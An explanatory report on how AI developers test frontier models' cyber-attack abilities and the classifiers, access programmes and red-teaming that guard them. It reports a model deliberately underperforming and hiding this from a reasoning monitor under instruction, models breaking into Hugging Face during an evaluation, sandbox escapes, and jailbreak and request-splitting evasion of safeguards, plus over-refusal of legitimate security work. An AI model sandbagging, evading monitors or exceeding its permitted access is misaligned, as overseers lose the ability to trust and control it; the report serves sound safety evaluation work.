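Developers often test a model before they add safeguards, to measure its full ability, and again afterward, to see how much the safeguards help. They also often test it close to release, because late training can change what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes five main kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find weaknesses in a small, isolated system or solve a security puzzle, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. These exercises are easy to score and easy to make harder. But the model gets a clear goal, which real attackers often lack, and it may have seen published solutions during training. Scores also aren't comparable between developers, because they give their models different tools.

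A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long series of steps, as in a real break-in. This makes the test more realistic, but the Forum warns that the network may have no defenders. A model whose activity is easy to detect could then succeed in the test but get caught in a real company's network.

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers can run on many models. They have two well-known problems: contamination, where material about the test gets into the training data and inflates the score, and saturation, where models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the retirement of both tests the company had used to assess High cyber ability, an internal capture-the-flag set and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them.

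Scoring can go wrong too. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, did not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check each solution.

Developers also choose different benchmarks. In the Forum's partial list, the only one that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in ordinary software. Its scores are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack.

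In an expert trial, security specialists probe the model themselves or watch it work on a realistic target. They can follow up surprising results, which an automated test can't do. But the outcome depends on who the experts are and how much time they have, and another team would struggle to repeat the trial exactly.

Controlled trials measure human uplift directly by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as search engines, then comparing their results. They best match thresholds like Amazon's and Microsoft's, which are about what a model adds to a person's ability. But the trials take time, need many participants, and can't show what a model would do alone. OpenAI based its finding about Astra on benchmarks and expert trials, which fits thresholds that are mostly about automation.

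All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could stay below a threshold it should have crossed. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra did this only under instruction, and sandbagging can't explain a high score, but future findings that a model is not dangerous will be harder to trust.

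### From test results to a finding

No single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would. The Forum suggests that developers look at bottlenecks for attackers, such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware or gaining wider access once inside a system, and ask whether the model does much better at these steps than other available tools.

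OpenAI sets in advance the automated test scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new level. According to its compliance framework, some of these tests can help rule a level out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. The company then considers other evidence, such as expert trials and outside tests, before making an overall judgement. When it couldn't rule a level out, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as it did with Astra in August 2026 after only a few days of results.

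### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tested. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit if it runs code of its own choosing in at least one of five attempts.

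The score is limited evidence of whether Astra meets the Critical threshold, because that threshold concerns unreported flaws, while the tested flaws were already public and Astra had the patches. OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The exploit was real, but it relied on Astra's memory of old flaws and didn't test whether Astra could handle an unfamiliar one.

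OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and used far less text. This largely addresses the concern that Astra had memorised the flaws, though the new test is small and covers only one program. OpenAI also gave Astra the wider cyber permissions of vetted defenders for this test, so the results reflect the model's ability, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

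During this test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. This is closer to the Critical threshold than anything in the original benchmark, because Astra found the flaws itself. OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers.

Other tests broadened the picture:

- SRE-Bench asks a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI calls it contamination-free because its 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs. Astra solved 99.2% with four tries at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
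- Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol one.
- ExploitGym has 869 challenges, including 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Astra again did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran a version without internet access, since its models had broken into Hugging Face during an earlier run of this evaluation.

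The expert trials matched the Critical threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because the threshold requires a model to work without human help.

In one trial, Astra escaped the sandbox of a widely used browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The second result is much stronger evidence because it concerns software that people use. In a separate trial, Astra took over a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

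OpenAI also had an outside company, Irregular, test Astra. On a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In another test of long attacks, it solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. It was weakest at avoiding detection, where it succeeded 52% of the time.

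Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own trials, in which Astra defeated a browser and an operating system that OpenAI considered hardened. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI also gave Astra web access in its expert trials, while Irregular tested it without the public internet.

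The published evidence is strong on the most important point, that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them without human guidance. The evidence is weaker on whether Astra can do this in "many" hardened critical systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI's own experts described two such targets, a browser and an operating system, which differ from a power grid or a bank. A stricter reading of "many" or "hardened" might have kept Astra at High, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

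## What safeguards against cyber misuse do developers describe, and how do they test them?

A developer that wants to release a model with dangerous cyber skills has to keep most users from using them. The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five kinds: limiting what a model knows, training it to respond safely, detecting harmful use, controlling access, and helping the rest of society defend itself.

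Limiting what a model knows has so far played little part in preventing cyber attacks. In a general report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum explains that removing everything an attacker could use from the training data would make the model much worse at legitimate security work. Techniques for removing a skill from a trained model are experimental, and modest retraining may restore the skill.

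Developers mostly leave cyber skills in the model and surround it with several safeguards, a strategy known as defence in depth. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. For biology, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from the detectors that back them up, to make it less likely that both fail together. Even so, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks tailored to each safeguard got past several of them.

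### Who may use the model

A developer's first safeguard is to limit access to a model, which it can do by checking users' identities, excluding certain countries or giving different people different versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, both released that June. The public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and a small number of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

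Developers can also release a model in stages. They start with a small group, closely monitor how people use the model, and widen access if the safeguards work. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the first testers to vetted defenders.

Staged release delays access, including for defenders. The Forum adds that small organisations may lack the staff or money to pass a strict vetting process. Access control also can't stop an approved user who turns malicious, so developers still need safeguards on what the model does.

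### Refusals and partial answers

Once a request reaches the model, the next safeguard is the model's training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people, or another AI system applying written principles, judge better. For example, a security expert might compare two answers to an ambiguous question about a common database attack, one that gives the attack in detail and one that explains how it works so that the reader can prevent it. Rewarding the second answer teaches the model to help without providing the attack itself.

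In safe completion, a model gives the harmless part of an answer instead of refusing outright. A student who asks about a type of software flaw can learn why it arises and how to fix it, but won't get a working exploit. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting, which it can switch on for accounts that look risky. Under that setting, the model refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally accept.

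Trained refusals need no separate system to check each message, but they can make a model too cautious. A model trained against one kind of trick may start to refuse innocent questions that resemble it. A more basic limit is that safety training changes a model's behavior but leaves its underlying ability in place. Some inputs, called jailbreaks, still bring that ability out, and further training can remove the refusals altogether. Refusals are therefore weak protection for an open-weight model.

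### Classifiers

A classifier automatically labels requests, answers or a model's internal activity as harmful or harmless. The Forum describes several kinds, with different drawbacks.

| Detector | How it works | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | A general language model follows instructions to judge each message | Easy to set up, but slow and expensive at scale | Can miss a harmful plan spread over many messages or accounts |
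| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled examples gives each message a probability of harm | Takes longer to build, but is cheaper to run | Needs examples that separate harmful from legitimate work |
| Probe | A small detector reads activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer | Very cheap and fast | Usually needs retraining for every new model, and may fail on unfamiliar cases |
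| Static analysis | A program checks the model's code for fixed patterns | Fast and consistent | Misses anything that depends on context |

Probes can detect problems that don't show in the text because they monitor the model's internal activity. They are less reliable on complex cases, so a developer may want to run a slower check before acting on their results.

For Astra, OpenAI first uses fast classifiers to check whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model that can reason about OpenAI's policy assigns the answer to a category and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's activations as it writes. When they detect a likely problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue.

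When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sent the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. This makes a mistaken block less disruptive for someone whose task the older model can handle.

### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

In July 2026, Anthropic set out four classes of cyber request that its classifiers should tell apart. The classes include *prohibited uses*, such as making ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders. *Benign uses* include fixing known flaws and studying the records of a break-in. *Low-risk dual use* covers work that mostly helps defenders, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find.

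*High-risk dual use* is the hardest class. It includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own systems. The specialists have to imitate criminals, so whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed. Anthropic chose to block this class in Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

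The other boundaries are also unclear. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as testing whether an attack can evade security software. It also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while letting it look for easier ones. The classifier therefore has to account for both the subject of a request and how hard the flaw is to find, and which flaws it should block changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

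Biology is also dual use, and Anthropic expected Fable 5's biology classifiers to block many legitimate users. But an attacker who wants a biological weapon still has to do difficult laboratory work. OpenAI reasons that such an attacker would probably need tailored help at many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer than about persistent probing. A working exploit, by contrast, is ready to use, and a model with the right tools may be able to run it. Many companies also do routine security work, so broadly blocking it affects more people than blocking research into dangerous viruses.

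### The false-alarm problem

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests to a model are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It misses 50 malicious requests and flags 950, but it also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it flags are malicious.

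These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the choices a developer has.

| Set-up | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Stricter classifier that catches 99% and wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Basic classifier, then a second check that confirms 90% of malicious flags and clears 90% of harmless ones | 855 | 999 | 46% |
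| Basic classifier, but verified defenders, who caused 80% of false alarms, are exempt | 950 | 1,998 | 32% |

The stricter classifier catches 40 more malicious requests but raises almost 40,000 more false alarms. The second check removes most false alarms but lets another 95 malicious requests through. Exempting defenders seems to offer the best trade-off, but only if we assume that none of them are attackers.

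The results depend heavily on how common attacks are. If 100 of the million requests were malicious instead of 1,000, fewer than 1% of the basic classifier's flags would be right. The 1% false alarm rate also understates the effect on some users. Most people never ask about exploits and would rarely be blocked, but a security researcher might be blocked every day.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Although Anthropic considered the technique minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the classifier would also interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often.

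### Monitoring accounts, human review and bans

In the basic example, a developer that banned every flagged user could ban about ten innocent people for each attacker, so a flag is more useful as a reason to investigate further. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* accordingly states that being blocked doesn't by itself mean a user broke the rules.

Developers monitor accounts over time. Someone who asks many questions within an hour, each more specific about how to exploit a flaw, may stand out even if no single question does. OpenAI judges the cyber risk of a whole operation, because steps that are acceptable on their own can add up to an attack.

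OpenAI can strengthen its response as the evidence grows. It may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter filters, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Customers whose apps have many users can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole app.

People are often better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow. At five minutes per flag, the 10,940 flags in the basic example would take one reviewer about 114 eight-hour days. OpenAI therefore uses automated review first and sends only some accounts to people.

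Monitoring also requires records that some customers don't want a developer to keep. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models when it can't retain data. OpenAI has the same concern about outside platforms that give it little information about who is making a request or why. Not retaining data protects an honest company's secrets, but it also makes attackers harder to spot. Even with full records, a developer may ban an attacker only after they have got what they needed.

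### Measures outside the product

Developers can also make attacks less damaging, for example by telling other developers, governments and security teams how criminals are misusing models. Another company can then update its safeguards before it sees the same behaviour. The Forum warns that privacy law, commercial secrets and a lack of trust hinder this sharing, particularly across borders. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

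Developers also use their models to find flaws in widely used software and report them to its maintainers. After Astra's expert trials, OpenAI had the model write reports and patches for the flaws it had found. A patch prevents any attacker from exploiting the flaw, including those who use a competitor's model or no AI at all, whom the safeguards on OpenAI's own product can't stop. But patching works only when maintainers release the fix and users install it. The Forum also worries that organisations with more resources will get most of the benefit from AI-assisted defence.

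### Trusted access and the problem of vetting

A trusted access programme lets vetted defenders use cyber capabilities that the developer withholds from ordinary users. It addresses the false-alarm problem by adding information about who sent a request and why, which a classifier can't get from the request itself.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trusted-access pilot, alongside stronger safeguards for everyone else. Developers can give access to a few organisations they choose or let anyone apply. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI offered wider access in tiers, giving more capabilities to users who completed more verification. A short list is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the people who maintain and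 defend software.

Anthropic has since adopted tiers too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three:

- For defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, an individual can apply with a government photo ID and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- For penetration testing and exploit development, only organisations can apply. A company's own testing team has to show that it has a real security programme, that its members have relevant skills and that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The intended wait is two weeks, but high demand has made it longer.
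- For testing critical systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government, and sets no target for how long this takes.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

The Forum says vetting is difficult because people can forge credentials, change jobs or misuse their position inside an honest company, and because manual checks don't scale. Verification can establish who someone is and where they work much more reliably than what they intend. A developer that asks for more evidence will probably admit fewer criminals, but it will also turn away more independent researchers and small firms. Anthropic offers small testing firms a separate route, though they still need at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

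Because vetting can fail, trusted users usually accept more supervision in exchange for fewer blocks. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and asks for stronger login security to make approved accounts harder for outsiders to take over. It caps the penetration testing tier at 75 users per organisation and the critical systems tier at 25. These conditions limit the damage from a bad vetting decision, but they may deter organisations that handle classified or confidential material.

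Safeguards can also delay security work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude blocked his security work and how Anthropic approved his application a few days after he registered. A wait of a few days is a nuisance during planned research, but it would be far more serious in an emergency like the one at Hugging Face.

### How developers test safeguards

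The simplest test is a fixed set of prompts. The Forum recommends including requests that a model should refuse, requests that call for a limited answer, and requests that it should answer in full. Without the last group, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Developers can run the same set on every new version to see whether old weaknesses have come back.

The two most important measures of a classifier are recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The basic classifier in the example has a recall of 95% and a precision of 9%, so a developer that published only the recall would not disclose that most of the user requests the classifier flags are harmless.

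Developers test safeguards both separately and together. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers. These tests show how well the model's trained refusals work, but they understate the protection in the finished product. Testing the whole system better reflects what an attacker would face and can reveal problems that arise only when the parts interact.

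Fixed prompts can't adapt, so developers also use red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Good testers need to know how language models fail and how real cyber attacks work. Developers often give them advantages that attackers lack. For example, OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's confidential safeguard policies, and four outside firms learned which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. If well-informed testers find nothing serious, that is better evidence than a failed attack by an outsider, but it still covers only the methods the testers tried in the time they had.

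To judge how serious a jailbreak is, OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks, then whether the model can still do the task well. The second check is needed because a jailbreak may make a model comply but also make it much less competent.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. For example, a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale helps developers decide what to fix first, but the score depends heavily on the developer's view of what attackers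 can already do.

Testing has to continue after release because attackers keep looking for new methods. Developers can track how accurate their classifiers are, how attacks are changing and how often blocks stop them. They can also invite outsiders to report weaknesses, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. But developers can only count the misuse they detect, so a month with few cases may mean that the safeguards are working or that attackers have learned to avoid detection. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world still had important gaps.

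### What a refusal rate can show

A refusal rate is the share of test prompts that a model declines to help with. It is useful for comparing two models on the same prompts and for checking whether a new model resists jailbreaks that worked on an older one. If the new model refuses far more of them, its training has probably improved. The evidence is stronger if some prompts come from an attacker program that the developer didn't use in training. In OpenAI's fixed test of Astra, half of the prompts came from such a program.

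The rate of safe answers on these tests doesn't show how often a model gives harmful answers in normal use, because developers deliberately choose difficult prompts. OpenAI warns that its error rates on such prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. A model can also score higher because it is too cautious. OpenAI suspects this of GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models, which scored well on jailbreak tests but may refuse too many legitimate requests.

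The rate for single attempts also doesn't show how well a model resists someone who keeps trying. If a model refuses 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each failure and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which an automated attacker adapts over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers given ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time.

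## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about their cyber safeguards?

Developers describe their safeguards in similar terms, so comparing them requires specific questions. The disclosure checklist has eight items.

| Item | What a reader should be able to learn |
|---|---|
| Threshold finding | Whether the developer thinks the model has crossed a cyber threshold, and on what evidence |
| Safeguard layers | What stands between a user and the model's dangerous abilities |
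| Measured performance | How often the safeguards stop harmful requests, and in what test |
| Wrongly blocked users | How much legitimate work the safeguards prevent |
| Outside testers | Who attacked the safeguards, what access they had and what they found |
| Access terms | Who can use the withheld abilities, and on what conditions |
| Remaining weaknesses | What the developer knows can still get through |
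| Misuse found after release | What real attackers have done with the model |

A missing answer shows only that the developer hasn't disclosed something in that document. For example, OpenAI describes its published account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which also contains details that could help attackers, so OpenAI may have run tests that the summary leaves out. A long description of a safeguard is also not evidence that it works.

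### Which OpenAI models are Critical

OpenAI publishes its reasons for placing a model below a threshold as well as above one. On 22 September 2026, it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra system card and rated both High for cybersecurity. On OpenAI's test, built from recent browser flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did, compared with 31.5% for Astra. On Sandbox Bench, the smaller models each beat one of 22 targets, while Astra beat ten.

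These gaps are large enough to make the lower rating believable. Because of the rating, OpenAI gave the two models the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 generation instead of the newer set it built for Astra.

The difference between the product lines ended after eight weeks, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol as a lower-cost alternative to Astra, so Critical cyber ability reached the cheaper line within a single product cycle. The November card also lists the tests that informed the Critical finding separately from those included only for information, so readers can more easily see which results the finding depends on.

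OpenAI also says what it designed Astra's safeguards to prevent. It considers three catastrophes:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that an attacker needs. It considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. This fills a gap in the Preparedness Framework, whose cyber thresholds don't mention the attacker's skill. But OpenAI doesn't publish its conclusions for each scenario, so readers can't tell how much Astra would help an attacker in each case.

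### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI's best-known figure for Astra's cyber safeguards comes from *Path to Astra*, which reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore 8.5%, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of almost four-fifths. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get one harmful answer from Astra, and two or three from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both refusal rates are for the model alone, without the classifiers used in the finished product.

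OpenAI gave the two percentages in the blog post without describing the test. It explained in the system card, published two days later, that attacker models wrote the prompts. OpenAI built one of these models, GPT-Red, to find ways around its own models' refusals.

OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the test contained, but it gives 95% confidence intervals (ranges that probably contain the true rates) of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the standard formula, intervals that wide would come from roughly 350 prompts, with about 30 failures for Astra and 140 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large is almost certainly not due to chance. But a few hundred prompts are too few to learn much about rare jailbreaks, and an attacker may need only one that works reliably.

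The comparison also favours Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Some of Astra's lead may exist only because nobody had yet tailored the prompts to its weaknesses. The published score also combines prompts from attacker programs used in Astra's training with prompts from the one that OpenAI kept out of it. A separate score for that program's prompts would show much better whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the kinds it was trained on.

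OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers gives better evidence on that question. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones it used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

The system card gives refusal rates for other kinds of harm too.

| Jailbreak prompts about | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
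| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

Cyber attacks are Astra's weakest category here, even though cybersecurity is the only area OpenAI rates Critical for the model. The prompts differ between categories, so the cyber set may be harder. OpenAI splits its biology and violence results by severity but gives a single figure for cyber attacks, so a reader can't tell whether Astra's failures there were mostly minor or included help with a serious exploit.

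### Results that point the other way

OpenAI runs a separate cyber safety evaluation, which scores each response from 0, for clearly forbidden help, to 1, for a safe and permitted answer. Some tests come from real conversations. In others, the model works with tools in a simulated environment, and OpenAI bases the most realistic of these on records of users' real cyber work.

In the realistic simulations, Astra's average score was 0.997, up from 0.985 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real conversations, Astra scored 0.970, down from Sol's 0.983. The gap to a perfect score therefore shrank by four-fifths in the simulations and almost doubled on real conversations. The published table has no confidence intervals, so the decline may be noise. Even so, the jailbreak result alone gives a more favourable picture than the full results support.

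OpenAI's next generation, the two GPT-6.2 models, resisted jailbreaks less well. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after noticing this. He credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and says the change partly fixed the problem. Resistance to jailbreaks can therefore get worse from one release to the next, and the 91.5% figure applies only to the model that OpenAI released in September.

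### OpenAI's other safeguards and their testers

OpenAI backs up the model's own refusals with the classifiers and account checks covered earlier. For example, it says they stop ordinary users from using Astra to search for software flaws on a large scale or build an exploit that combines several flaws, even where the model's training alone might allow it. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI's monitors now also consider more past activity, which helps against attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations.

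OpenAI publishes results for the whole monitoring system. It tested the system on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations flagged by its investigators, and invented examples of behaviour it hadn't yet seen. Specialists in cybersecurity and biology checked the examples. OpenAI describes the monitor's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's, which suggests the improvement in Astra's protection came mainly from the model's training rather than better detection.

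OpenAI also used automated red-teaming to attack its own safeguards. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, measured in units of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 23 years on a single A100. The estimate covers only the model under attack and leaves out the programs that attacked it.

The attacks had two main results:

- Cyber jailbreaks that people had reported against earlier models produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on known attacks didn't either.
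- Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

The second result reveals more about Astra's weaknesses, but OpenAI gives fewer details about it. OpenAI doesn't say how many new jailbreaks it found, how much help they unlocked or how well the fixes worked. An attacker could use some of those details, but the number of jailbreaks would be much less risky to publish.

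The four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't name the firms in the card, so outsiders can't ask how long they worked or check their records. OpenAI also used ExploitBench to judge how much of its ability the model kept under each cyber jailbreak. That is a sensible test for help with exploits, but it could miss a jailbreak useful mainly for something else, such as writing ransomware.

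OpenAI is also more specific about some weaknesses than others. It names a programming interface that its monitoring of unauthorised model actions doesn't cover. On misuse, it says only that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, probably exist for any model of this type. It says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

### Daybreak and the cost to defenders

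Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, has two parts. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer blocks, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). OpenAI trained the first model available through Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits, and to refuse fewer risky dual-use requests. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced a successor trained to stay within the scope that a researcher sets (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

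Organisations can apply to Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security, or they get only the standard version. OpenAI says it is restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries, but doesn't list them in the card.

The system card reports how much difference Daybreak Blue makes. OpenAI gave the models security tasks that defenders might legitimately need help with and counted how many they completed.

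| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Playing the attacker in an authorised test | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and OpenAI's results show that it almost always refuses. These results are the clearest published measure of how much the safeguards hinder defenders. A security team without special access gets almost no help from one of the world's most capable hacking models in proving that a flaw is dangerous.

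Approved users still face limits. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as removing the guardrails that screen security requests, but says it continues to monitor approved users and block the most dangerous requests. In another OpenAI test, which covers a wide range of cyber requests, including many outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue.

These results don't show how often OpenAI interrupts legitimate users in everyday work. OpenAI publishes a related measure for biology, where Astra avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.8% of harmless test prompts, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.9%. The table of cyber safety results has no equivalent measure.

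OpenAI warns that its systems may slow, pause or stop work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an AI agent runs for a long time. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review it and continue. In a product that another company has built on OpenAI's models, the task simply stops.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

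Anthropic's first safeguard for its most capable cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, was to restrict access. In April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. Anthropic later explained that models of this class had begun to pose significant risks. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through the project before Fable 5 came out in June, according to SC Media.

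Limited release is a strong safeguard because an attacker without an account can't jailbreak the model. But it leaves out most defenders, which does more harm as more attackers get capable models from other developers.

Anthropic tried to reduce that downside by releasing Fable 5 to the public alongside the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Readers can see how the model compares with its predecessors, but not whether it crossed a cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy doesn't set one.

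Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 work in two stages. The first screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and the second checks more closely. Anthropic trained the classifiers on forbidden cyber exchanges and on attacks by its own automated red-teaming programs. OpenAI's system for Astra has a similar structure. It blocks harmful answers, whereas Anthropic's can pass the request to Opus 4.8.

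Passing requests to a weaker model also lets Anthropic measure how well the whole system works. If Fable 5's classifiers missed many cyber requests, its test scores would fall somewhere between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which indicates that the classifiers caught most of the test requests. This is useful evidence about the finished product, and it isn't directly comparable to the 91.5% refusal rate, which is for Astra alone. But the requests in standard cyber tests aren't disguised, as those of real attackers are, so Anthropic also had people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards, and describes the results in the card.

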